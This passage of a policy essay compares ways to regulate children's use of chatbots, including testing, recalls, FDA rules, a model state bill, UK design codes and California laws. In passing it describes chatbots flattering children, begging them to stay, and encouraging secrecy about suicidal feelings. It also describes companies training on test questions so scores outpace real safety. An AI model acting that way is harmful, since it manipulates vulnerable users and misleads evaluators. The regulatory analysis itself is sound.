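Automated tests would help with this, since a company could rerun them after every change. OpenAI has said it will begin publishing new evaluations for users under 18, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*. But a company that reruns the same test can also train its model on the questions, and its scores would then improve faster than the product itself, so outside testers would need to keep some questions secret.

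Even a perfect test of a chatbot's replies would not measure how months of use affect a child. A companion chatbot could answer every message faultlessly and still keep a 14-year-old up until two in the morning. Only a long-term study of real users could detect such effects.

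## Should chatbots need approval before release?

Many campaigners want tests like these to decide whether a company may release a chatbot. In July 2026 more than 100 organisations and experts, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, called on governments to require safety testing, according to 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats. A company has to test a new car seat, and parents can't use one that would let a child be thrown through the window.

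### The argument, premise by premise

The case for approval runs roughly as follows.

1. Chatbots can seriously harm children's health.
2. A company that makes its chatbot safer on its own loses users to competitors that don't.
3. Harm that comes to light only after release comes to light too late.
4. Tests before release can detect the danger.
5. So the maker should have to prove that the chatbot is safe before releasing it.

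The Raine case suggests how badly a chatbot can fail a child. Nobody knows how often this happens, but that doesn't defeat the argument for requiring approval before release. Frances Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide was dangerous when she withheld approval for it. Her decision was easier in one respect, because thalidomide was not yet on sale in the United States, whereas most American teenagers already use chatbots.

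The claim about competition is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a company that removes flattery may lose users. *From principles to practice* reports that some companies also told UNICEF that testing slows a launch and can expose them legally. A company that tests for a fault and finds one has created evidence for a future lawsuit. But the threat of liability can also lead a company to add protections, as when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat after it was sued.

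Finding a problem after release is too late for some harms but not others. A suicide is irreversible, and a child who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may find it painful to lose. But an operator can repair a faulty filter for every user within hours, which a toy maker cannot do with toys already in people's homes. Such faults are hard to notice, however, because the conversations are private.

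Testing can separate very bad chatbots from better ones, but it cannot yet show how months of use affect a 13-year-old. The argument for approval before release therefore supports requiring proof of safety only against dangers that tests can find. It also rests on an unstated assumption that children gain more from the testing than they lose by waiting for a tested chatbot. This is much more plausible for a romantic companion than for a maths tutor.

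### Bernstein's case for treating chatbots as a health risk

The law professor Gaia Bernstein makes the fullest version of the argument in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a brief for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She describes three layers of harm: companion chatbots lack reliable safeguards, their makers design them to create dependence, and they may disrupt children's social development. Most laws and bills deal only with the missing safeguards, for example by requiring a referral to a crisis line, so a chatbot could comply and still become a lonely child's only confidant.

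Bernstein's main proposal is to regulate software by its effect on health instead of its maker's intentions. Before launching a companion chatbot, a company would have to show that it operates within safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harm and changes in how people use it, such as how many hours they spend with it. Bernstein points out that companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes. She also asks whether schools should have to report on AI tutors that pupils treat as companions.

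Bernstein regards the power to order recalls as the most urgent, because many AI companions are already on sale. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but companies cooperate partly because a regulator could force them to. For chatbots, she suggests the "over-the-air" recall that carmakers use, in which the company repairs the product remotely and the owner does nothing. She leaves open whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body should hold this power.

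Bernstein argues that bills to ban companion chatbots for minors are recalls, because they would remove a product from one group of users until the company redesigns it. The bills would leave customer service and travel chatbots alone. She doesn't count a bill as a recall if it lets parents consent, because some children would keep access. She hopes that calling the bans recalls will calm fears of a nanny state, and notes that even a refusal by the FDA is rarely final. More than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

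A ban on simulated companionship is only partly comparable to a product recall. A regulator normally recalls a particular product after finding something wrong with it, whereas a ban removes a whole category, including products that nobody has tested. Under the ban, a company can bring its chatbot back by removing the companionship, but not by proving that the companion is safe for teenagers. A true recall scheme would need somebody to judge that proof.

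Parts of the health argument are also weaker than Bernstein suggests. She cites a fall in the time that Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. Companion chatbots were rare for nearly all of that period, so they can't explain most of the fall. The 21-day trial that compared an AI companion with word games found no overall difference in loneliness. Bernstein also says that AI systems modify themselves by learning from the data they receive, but a chatbot's model normally changes only when its developer changes it. Her conclusion that monitoring must continue after release still follows, because developers change their models often.

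### Why most chatbots fall outside medical device law

US law already requires proof of safety for some software. Since 2013, regulators have recognised that a program can be a medical device by itself. But under the intended-use rule, it counts as one only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body.

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device can depend on how it is advertised. Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot under different names. One advertises it as a treatment for anxiety disorder, which Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* lists among the claims that go beyond general wellness. The other says it helps people unwind. The first company's chatbot is a medical device and the second's probably isn't, although a distressed teenager would get the same replies from both.

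The rule therefore gives companies a reason to claim less. A company that tests its therapy chatbot in a trial and advertises the result exposes itself to FDA review, while one that sells a companion app with no evidence avoids it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reported in November 2026 that FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

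The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, published an argument that OpenAI can't take ChatGPT Health, which draws on users' medical records, outside medical device law just by saying that it isn't a diagnostic tool. But in January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that software "simply providing information" needs no FDA regulation unless the company claims it is medical grade, MeriTalk reported.

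Critics want the law to classify chatbots by what they do, not by what their developers claim. The research institute Data & Society found that people regularly use chatbots as mental health tools, whatever developers call them (*Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*). The American Medical Association has asked Congress to base a product's legal status on its function (*AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*). A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) defends the current distinction, arguing that apps claiming to treat depression should meet a higher standard, but a chatbot making no such claim offers general support, not clinical care.

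An advantage of the intended-use rule is that a company can usually tell in advance whether it applies. Bernstein's alternative is much broader, since almost anything a child does for three hours a day, including football and television, affects the child's health. She says FDA would not need more authority, but that is doubtful because the intended-use test is in the statute, and Congress would probably have to amend it.

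### What FDA's advisers said about children

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the members saw benefits, such as shorter waits for help. But they wanted trials that compared the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and counted how often it missed a person in danger.

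FDA then asked whether the answers would change for patients aged 21 or younger. The members wanted "a much higher evidentiary bar", continuous oversight by a clinician and large controlled trials in young people. They also thought developers should design the product separately for each age group, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). They were very uncomfortable with young people using such a chatbot without a prescription or a clinician.

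The chair said the meeting would not cover general chatbots. As a result, the committee would ask for large trials before a doctor could prescribe a chatbot to a depressed 15-year-old, but the same teenager can already discuss those feelings with ChatGPT without anyone having run such a trial. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, told the committee that the FDA should regulate AI companions as medical devices for this reason. Many young people already use them for mental health support.

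FDA has not gone that far. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that a company might first test its device on benchmarks and then confirm the results with patients. The law firm Katten stresses that the paper does not change policy or set out what evidence FDA will expect.

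### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a more concrete plan in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* is a draft that any US state could adopt. It covers every chatbot available to the general public, as well as any whose audience is likely to include minors. Before releasing one, the operator would need a certificate that it meets state standards on five categories of harm:

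- mental health harms, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, emotional dependency and grooming
- physical harm to the user or others, and child sexual abuse material
- misuse of minors' data
- design unsuited to the child's age, including features that keep children engaged
- financial exploitation

A state agency would write the standards with experts in child development, AI safety and adolescent mental health, and review them at least once a year. It would keep a list of at least five independent evaluators and assign one to each operator. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the operator or evaluate it for more than two cycles in a row. Operators would pay fees, scaled to their size, into a fund that pays the evaluators. A toy maker, by contrast, chooses and pays its own laboratory.

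The evaluator would try to break the chatbot's safeguards and test it with simulated minors from several age groups, including in long conversations. Its reports would be public. The operator would need a new evaluation after any substantive change, and at least every 12 months.

Certification would not protect an operator from lawsuits. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies might use an official authorisation to avoid responsibility when someone is hurt. The bill avoids this by making operators and developers liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if they took all reasonable care. State penalties would start at $7,500 for a negligent violation, and each minor affected by a "structural violation" would count separately, so a structural violation affecting 10,000 children would bring penalties of at least $75 million.

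Under the draft, the agency would have 180 days after the law took effect to publish its standards, but operators of existing chatbots would have to submit to an evaluation within three months. Evaluators might therefore have to start before the standards existed, and no company could launch a new chatbot until the standards were published.

### An operator that updates every month

The bill requires a new evaluation for certain changes, including changes to model weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training. An operator that changes its model every month would need at least 12 evaluations a year, plus more for any changes to its filters or content policies in between.

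The testing itself might be manageable. Suppose the state wanted 95% confidence that no more than one conversation in 1,000 fails, for each of three age groups and for both mental and physical harm. By the rule of three, each of the six combinations would need 3,000 conversations without a failure, or 18,000 in total for each update. A program could run those in days. If experts reviewed one conversation in 50 for ten minutes each, that would add 60 hours of work.

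Testing would take less time than the other steps, which include assigning the evaluator, arguing over borderline replies and writing a public report. If each evaluation took six weeks, the operator could release at most eight versions a year. The bill doesn't define "cycle", and if each evaluation counted as one, an operator that updates its chatbot monthly would need a new evaluator every two months.

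Urgent repairs are a bigger concern. An operator might discover that its filter misses a phrase teenagers use for self-harm. Changing a safety filter also requires a new evaluation, and the bill doesn't clearly say whether the operator could release the repaired version before the evaluation is finished. If it couldn't, children might be left with the faulty version for weeks. The drafters could solve this by letting operators release such repairs at once and having the evaluator check them afterwards.

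For other changes, FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices is a useful model. A company describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A chatbot operator could use such a plan for routine monthly updates and would need a full evaluation only for changes outside it, such as adding memory or a romantic persona.

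### Objections and replies

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects that "harm" is subjective. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose predicts that companies facing a vague duty will block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed also worried about refusals. The institute would have an agency and outside experts define the standards, and they could start with a short list of known hazards, as toy committees did. For example, an agency can count how often a chatbot gives a suicidal child information about methods. Ambrose also praises a Utah law that requires a mental health chatbot to pose no greater risk than a human therapist, which assumes that somebody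 can measure the risk. The objection is much stronger against Bernstein's demand that companies prove their products don't displace relationships, because no short test for that exists.

Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told FDA's advisers that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible, especially for an agency short of staff. She still wants randomised trials for mental health devices. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, replied to a similar question that developers should keep testing their own systems while FDA audits how they do it. That would be practical, but it relies on companies to report their own failures. Two MIT speakers, Celi and Hilel, proposed avoiding this problem by requiring companies to give independent researchers a technical connection for testing each model.

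**Cost to small firms.** Cooper, who runs the software company CooperSoft, told the same meeting that small digital health companies already struggle with the cost of regulation, and asked for wider fee reductions. The model bill's sliding fees would help small firms pay the evaluator, but would not make up for months of lost sales. A small operator that licenses its AI model from a developer would also need a new evaluation whenever the developer changed the model. FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of a file on the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorise any use, and each company would still have to prove its own device safe, but it might spare them some repeated work. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because their products can also put children at risk, as when a bear made by FoloToy, then a start-up, told testers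 where to find knives.

**Lost benefits.** More than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, according to Ambrose, who argues that safe chatbots could help children there at any hour. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest because it makes the wellness app Ash, told FDA's advisers that well-designed products can do good at low risk and don't need overly prescriptive new rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern when he vetoed a bill on children's chatbots in 2025, saying that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Bernstein replies that a company can redesign a rejected product and resubmit it. But a child may need the product in the meantime, so lawmakers should require approval only for products whose risks justify the wait. The model bill has no such limit and would apparently cover a shop's customer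 service chatbot.

Ambrose would separate companion chatbots from general assistants, but many children have personal conversations with general assistants too. Ambrose also rejects comparisons with tobacco and alcohol because those products always harm children, whereas chatbots differ from one another. That difference is a good argument against banning all chatbots, but it is also a reason to test each one.

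**Free speech.** Ambrose argues that the government will probably violate the First Amendment if it decides which chatbot content is harmful to children. Bernstein replies that features such as flattery and simulated attachment are product design, not expression. She cites Garcia's lawsuit and a March 2026 verdict in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor caused by their design. Those cases concern compensation after an injury, whereas approval would require a company to get permission before its chatbot says anything to the public. American courts are especially suspicious of rules like that. Requiring crisis referrals or limiting manipulative replies when users say goodbye would be legally safer for a state than listing forbidden subjects, though there are few rulings so far and Bernstein is more confident than they justify.

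**Drift to unregulated products.** Ambrose points out that children often get around bans and that companies can operate from abroad. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove unapproved companions from their American app stores and have payment companies stop serving the rest, as the United States has done with online gambling. She accepts that some children would still reach unapproved products. Her plan would work best against paid apps and worst against free websites and models that people can run on their own computers. A rule that left teenagers with no approved chatbot worth using would make those alternatives more attractive, which is another reason to approve good products quickly.

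### Medicines, medical devices or toys?

The model bill is closer to toy law than to drug law, although its supporters talk about approval. It amounts to third-party certification by a state-appointed tester, and nobody would have to prove that a chatbot has any benefit. Bernstein wants true pre-market approval.

| Question | Bernstein's proposal | Future of Life Institute's bill | Medical devices (US) |
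|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety? | The company launching the companion | The operator | The company that intends a medical use |
| To what standard? | Working safeguards, no excessive use, no displaced relationships | State standards for five categories of harm | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and works for its intended use |
| Who does the testing? | Presumably the company, with a regulator judging the results | An evaluator assigned by the state | The company, with FDA reviewing the evidence where the risk requires it |
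| What triggers a new test? | Not specified, but monitoring never stops | Any substantive change, and at least every 12 months | A significant change, unless an accepted plan covers it |
| What follows failure? | No launch, or a recall until the company redesigns the product | No release, with penalties and lawsuits | No sale, or a recall |

Medical device law is the closest model for approving chatbots. It covers products from bandages to pacemakers and requires more evidence as the risk rises. Chatbots vary just as much in risk. Drug law is a poor fit for a general assistant because it requires a company to show a benefit for a stated use, and an assistant has thousands of uses. Toy law is useful mainly for its tests of known hazards, which a regulator could adapt to check how chatbots respond to users in crisis and how they handle sexual content.

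Lawmakers would have to replace the intended-use rule, however, because it exempts most chatbots. Bernstein's test of effects on health is hard to apply before anyone has measured those effects. A regulator could more easily check whether minors use a product, whether it remembers them, and whether it acts as a friend or partner. Under these criteria, a shop's chatbot would need no approval, a general assistant used by teenagers would have to pass standard tests, and a companion offered to 14-year-olds would need a controlled trial with people of that age.

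Even that trial could not work quite like a drug trial. During a year-long trial, an operator that updated monthly would replace the model about a dozen times. Patricia Areán, who designs trials of digital mental health tools, advised the FDA's committee that experts should monitor the dialogue as the model changes, and that a new therapeutic approach should require a separate trial. A trial of a companion chatbot would have to test the features likely to stay the same, such as its persona, its memory and any limit on nightly use.

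## Age-appropriate design codes

Some governments already have age-appropriate design codes, which set rules for the lasting features of online services that children are likely to use, such as default settings. A company doesn't need permission to launch, but a regulator can fine it later for a bad design. Britain introduced its code in 2020 and California passed a similar law in 2022, both before ChatGPT came out.

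### The UK Children's Code

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, gave companies until September 2021 to conform to its Children's Code. The full text, *Age appropriate design* (2022), covers apps, games, websites and connected toys that process personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. It applies even to services that are not aimed at children. "Likely" means more probable than not, and depends on how much the service appeals to children and how well the company keeps them out.

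A company that thinks children are unlikely to use its service should record its reasons. If a significant number of children use it anyway, the company must either follow the code or review its barriers to their access. General assistants clearly meet the test, since Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that use in November was well above adults' among children. Companion apps that set a minimum age of 18 can't rely on that limit alone, because the ICO's *Likely to be accessed by children* tells adult-only services to check whether children use them in practice.

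The code exempts services that specifically offer counselling to children, but not general wellbeing apps. A chatbot that offers children counselling could therefore fall outside the code, although ordinary data protection law would still apply.

| Standard | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Best interests | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design |
| 2. Impact assessment | Assess and reduce the risks to children from its use of data |
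| 3. Age-appropriate application | Establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk, or apply the code to everyone |
| 4. Transparency | Explain its use of data in language that suits the child's age |
| 5. Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses of data shown to harm children's wellbeing, or that go against official advice |
| 6. Policies | Enforce its own published rules, including age limits |
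| 7. Default settings | Start with high privacy unless it has a compelling reason not to |
| 8. Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what the features a child is using need |
| 9. Data sharing | Keep children's data to itself unless it has a compelling reason to disclose it |
| 10. Geolocation | Leave location tracking off by default and show when it is on |
| 11. Parental controls | Show the child when a parent is monitoring them |
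| 12. Profiling | Leave profiling off by default unless it has a compelling reason |
| 13. Nudge techniques | Not steer children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy |
| 14. Connected toys | Build in tools that make the toy conform to the code |
| 15. Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns |

The impact assessment is the nearest thing in the code to a safety test, but each company writes its own. The company assesses how its use of data could affect children of different ages and explains how it will reduce the risks. The ICO doesn't normally see the assessment before launch.

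Default settings matter because many people never change them. The code lets a child change most settings, but the company must first give suitable information and advice.

The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has obeyed data protection law, though breaking the code is not an offence in itself. A serious breach of data protection law can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 5, 2026, the law itself has required companies to consider children's needs when designing such services, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

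### The Reddit and Imgur fines

In February 2026 the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million (ICO, *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures*, 2026) and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. MediaLab had no age checks, used the data of children under 13 without parental consent and had not written an impact assessment, according to SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children's privacy failures*. The ICO based Reddit's fine on the number of children affected, the possible harm, how long the failings lasted and the company's global turnover. Reddit said it intended to appeal.

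The decisions matter for companion apps because the ICO rejected the argument that a service "not aimed at children" needs no impact assessment (DLA Piper, *UK*, 2026). A service can still fall under the code even if its terms of use restrict it to adults, according to Kennedys' *What the ICO's decision to fine Reddit means for children's privacy*. The same article lists an earlier £12.7 million fine for TikTok.

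Enforcement took years. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026) dates the failings from September 2021, when companies had to start conforming, to September 2025. Imgur then blocked all British users within three weeks of learning that the ICO meant to fine its owner (Lewis Silkin's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026)). The block protected British children from Imgur but also denied British adults access to the site.

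MediaLab had skipped the most basic steps. A large chatbot company is more likely to write a long impact assessment but underrate some risk in it, and the MediaLab case gives little idea of how the ICO would judge that.

### California's law in court

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act also covers services that children are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued to block it on free speech grounds. In the first round, the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, held that the requirement to write impact assessments probably violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak, according to NetChoice. California therefore probably can't enforce its version of the British code's main safety requirement. American companies whose services British children are likely to use must still write an assessment under British law.

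A lower court blocked the law again in March 2025, and the Ninth Circuit narrowed that order on March 12, 2026. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that NetChoice hadn't justified blocking the age-estimation rule or the definition of which services the law covers. But the court agreed that the restrictions on using children's data and the ban on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) were probably too vague to be constitutional. The decision revived the requirement for protective default settings, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

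Both sides claimed success. NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged were still blocked. Ariel Fox Johnson, who advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the law, wrote in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court had twice thrown out most of the lower court's order. The accounts seem to differ because NetChoice counted only the provisions it had challenged individually.

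The case went back to the lower court. Holland & Knight warned in March that the law could remain unenforceable for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary stay when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge.

Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont have also passed design codes. Holland & Knight noted that some of the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague also appear in other states' codes. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit partly blocks California child online safety law* (2026) reported that another appeals court was considering some of the same issues and might disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

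The ICO presents the flexibility of its standards as a strength, but American courts may strike down a flexible rule because companies can't tell what it forbids. A narrow rule, such as one requiring a chatbot's memory to be off by default for users under 16, would be clear but could still face a free speech challenge.

### The EU's advisory guidelines

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. They cover age verification, independent audits and procedures for escalating problems. Besliu (2025) stresses in *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that the guidelines are advisory. The Act's duty to protect minors is binding, however, so a platform that ignores the guidelines must protect minors in some other way.

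The guidelines cover online platforms, which spread content that users post, so they suit a chatbot inside a social network better than a companion app that talks to one child in private. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained to Besliu that Europe has strict rules for medical devices "or even toys" but lets companies release chatbots that give psychological advice.

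### What changed for British children

Britain regulates content separately from data. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the services it covers to protect everyone from illegal content and under-18s from harmful or age-inappropriate content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Ofcom enforces the Act. The duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Companies assess their own risks, as they do under the Children's Code.

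The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) reports that improvements companies made to their products between April 2024 and October 2025 had affected more than three million child users. That total includes children whose profiles became private by default, whether or not a stranger would ever have contacted them. Howse (2026) reported in *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* that the ICO extended its work on the code by six months in August 2026 and planned to publish findings on its impact this winter.

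About seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom in November and December 2025 that they had encountered harmful content online, much the same as in March and April, before the new duties took effect. The share who had encountered it through personalised feeds was 35%, compared with 37% before (STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*). The share of children who told an adult about harmful content improved from 10% to 15%, a statistically significant change, according to the Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*.

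The main measure shows no sign of a benefit so far, and *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reported the same conclusion from Ofcom in October. This doesn't prove that the Act failed, because the second survey began only about four months after the duties took effect and Ofcom had no comparison group of children without the law. Jeremy Wright, the minister who oversaw the original plans for the Act, also told a House of Lords committee in November 2026 that standing still could be an achievement if online harms are multiplying.

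The uncorrected transcript of that hearing, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), also records a disagreement about how specific such laws should be. Wright defended broad duties because a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost immediately. He blamed Ofcom for using less power than the Act gives it. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the Act's approach, also prefers broad duties, but she noted that Ofcom had concentrated on removing content and checking ages, the two measures the Act names explicitly. If regulators mostly enforce what a law spells out, campaigners who want them to act on manipulative chatbots should push for the law to name that behaviour.

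All of these figures concern social media and other online services in general. They can't show whether a design code makes chatbots safer.

### Applying a design code to a chatbot

A social network can classify stored posts, remove some and keep others out of a child's feed. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, points out that nobody can screen a chatbot's reply before it exists. So American laws that apply when a third of a site's content is pornographic make little sense for a chatbot. CSMaP thinks risk-based rules such as design codes may adapt better, but says they are underspecified and may be hard to enforce.

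The Children's Code does cover much of a chatbot service beyond the replies themselves. If a chatbot keeps notes on a child's quarrel with a friend so that it can ask about it later, those notes are personal data. So is a guess that the child is depressed, because the code covers inferences as well as facts. Under the standards on profiling and data minimisation, the operator of a companion chatbot would probably have to leave long-term memory off for children unless it could show a compelling reason to turn it on. Standard 6 would require an app that sets a minimum age of 18 to enforce it. If a parent can monitor a child's chats, the operator must make that obvious to the child.

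The code is much less clear about manipulative farewells. The standard on nudging concerns data and privacy settings, so it doesn't plainly forbid a chatbot from begging a child to stay. Standard 5 might forbid this if the operator uses the child's data to keep her talking, but it requires evidence that such use harms children. Nearly all the relevant experiments have involved adults.

The code's biggest gap is the content of the replies. A chatbot could set every privacy setting to high by default, remember nothing and still encourage a suicidal boy to keep his pain from his parents. 5Rights' *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues for stronger enforcement. A lawyer could also argue that producing such a reply from the boy's messages is itself a harmful use of his data. But the Reddit and Imgur decisions concerned age checks and missing paperwork, so they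 offer little support for reading the code that broadly.

### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act doesn't cover some chatbots, although it would be the natural way to regulate their replies. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if users can share content with each other through it, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can generate pornography. An operator could therefore bring a companion chatbot under the Act, or take it out, by adding or removing web search, without changing how it talks to children.

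In 2026 Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images created by Grok, but because of this gap it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Data protection law has no such restriction, and the ICO opened investigations into both X and Grok's developer, xAI (SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok*, 2026).

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, gave ministers the power to close the gap (Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*). They have not used it yet. On December 8 the government opened a consultation on which AI services to include and what to require of them, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations to Parliament later that year. Operators would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal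 content, and Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, so the change would cover some of the worst replies. It would not cover flattery or emotional dependence, which are legal. Yet the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs in 2025 that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). The government has separate plans to restrict romantic AI companions to adults. It is also considering compulsory breaks for under-18s, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government announces social media curfews and anti-addiction controls* (2026).

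Britain's Department for Education does address dependence directly in its standards for AI products in schools and colleges. It tells developers not to imply that a chatbot has emotions and not to cultivate personal relationships with users, CMS reports. It also lists phrases to avoid, including "You can trust me" and "No one else will understand". A tester could count those phrases in transcripts, but could not measure compliance with a duty to consider a child's best interests that way. However, the standards are for suppliers to schools and colleges, so they don't cover a companion app on a child's own phone.

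### A design code beside a toy standard

The table compares the two British systems with American toy law.

| Question | UK Children's Code | Online Safety Act (children's duties) | Toys (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety? | The operator, if the ICO challenges its use of data | The operator of a service that the Act covers | The maker or importer |
| To what standard? | 15 flexible standards, applied according to risk | Protection from harmful content, with detail in Ofcom's codes | Published limits and tests for known hazards |
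| Who does the testing? | Nobody has to test the product, and the operator writes its own impact assessment | The operator assesses its own risks | An independent laboratory |
| What triggers a new test? | A change in risk should prompt a review of the assessment | A significant change to the service requires a new risk assessment | A change that could affect compliance, plus regular retests |
| What follows failure? | A reprimand, an order to change or a fine | An investigation and possibly a fine | No legal sale, or a recall and possible penalties after sale |

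The codes do better than toy law on age and on updates. They protect teenagers until 18, whereas American toy testing covers only toys for children under 13. The codes also still apply after an operator changes the product remotely. They could also deal with talking toys that record nearby conversations, which toy testers don't check for.

The weakness of these codes is that compliance is hard to prove. Two honest companies could assess the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is safe for a 13-year-old, whereas two laboratories that measure the lead in the same toy should get nearly the same answer. Regulators could reduce such disagreements by adding tests to the codes. For example, they could require operators to test their chatbots with simulated minors before each significant update and publish how often the chatbots claim to have feelings or discourage the simulated child from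 ending the conversation.

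## Laws written for chatbots

From July 2027, California will require a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. The company writes the assessment itself, and nobody has to approve it. From January 2027, New York will ban twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, but it won't require any tests.

### SB 243, California's first chatbot law

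SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026. Pluribus News reported that New York acted earlier in 2025, requiring crisis referrals and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

Under SB 243, an operator may not run a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. The operator must also state that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

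Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). Operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. That reporting starts on July 1, 2027, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes.

The law requires little of an operator that never finds out how old its users are. The break reminder is also weak. Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day, so he would have seen at most about one reminder a day.

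### What Adam's Law changes

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It keeps SB 243's crisis protocol for all users but replaces the three duties towards known minors with much more detailed ones. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

The repeal takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until July 1, so California may have fewer rules for children in the first half of 2027 than it has now.

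The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong expect that to include some general assistants. An operator that keeps minors out has to check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from nearly all the other requirements. Excluding teenagers is therefore cheaper than building a safe product for them.

For operators that admit minors, the text published by CalMatters (2026) sets out the main requirements.

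**Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination to children. It must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and name any child-safety experts who helped. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take "reasonable" measures to reduce the risks it found.

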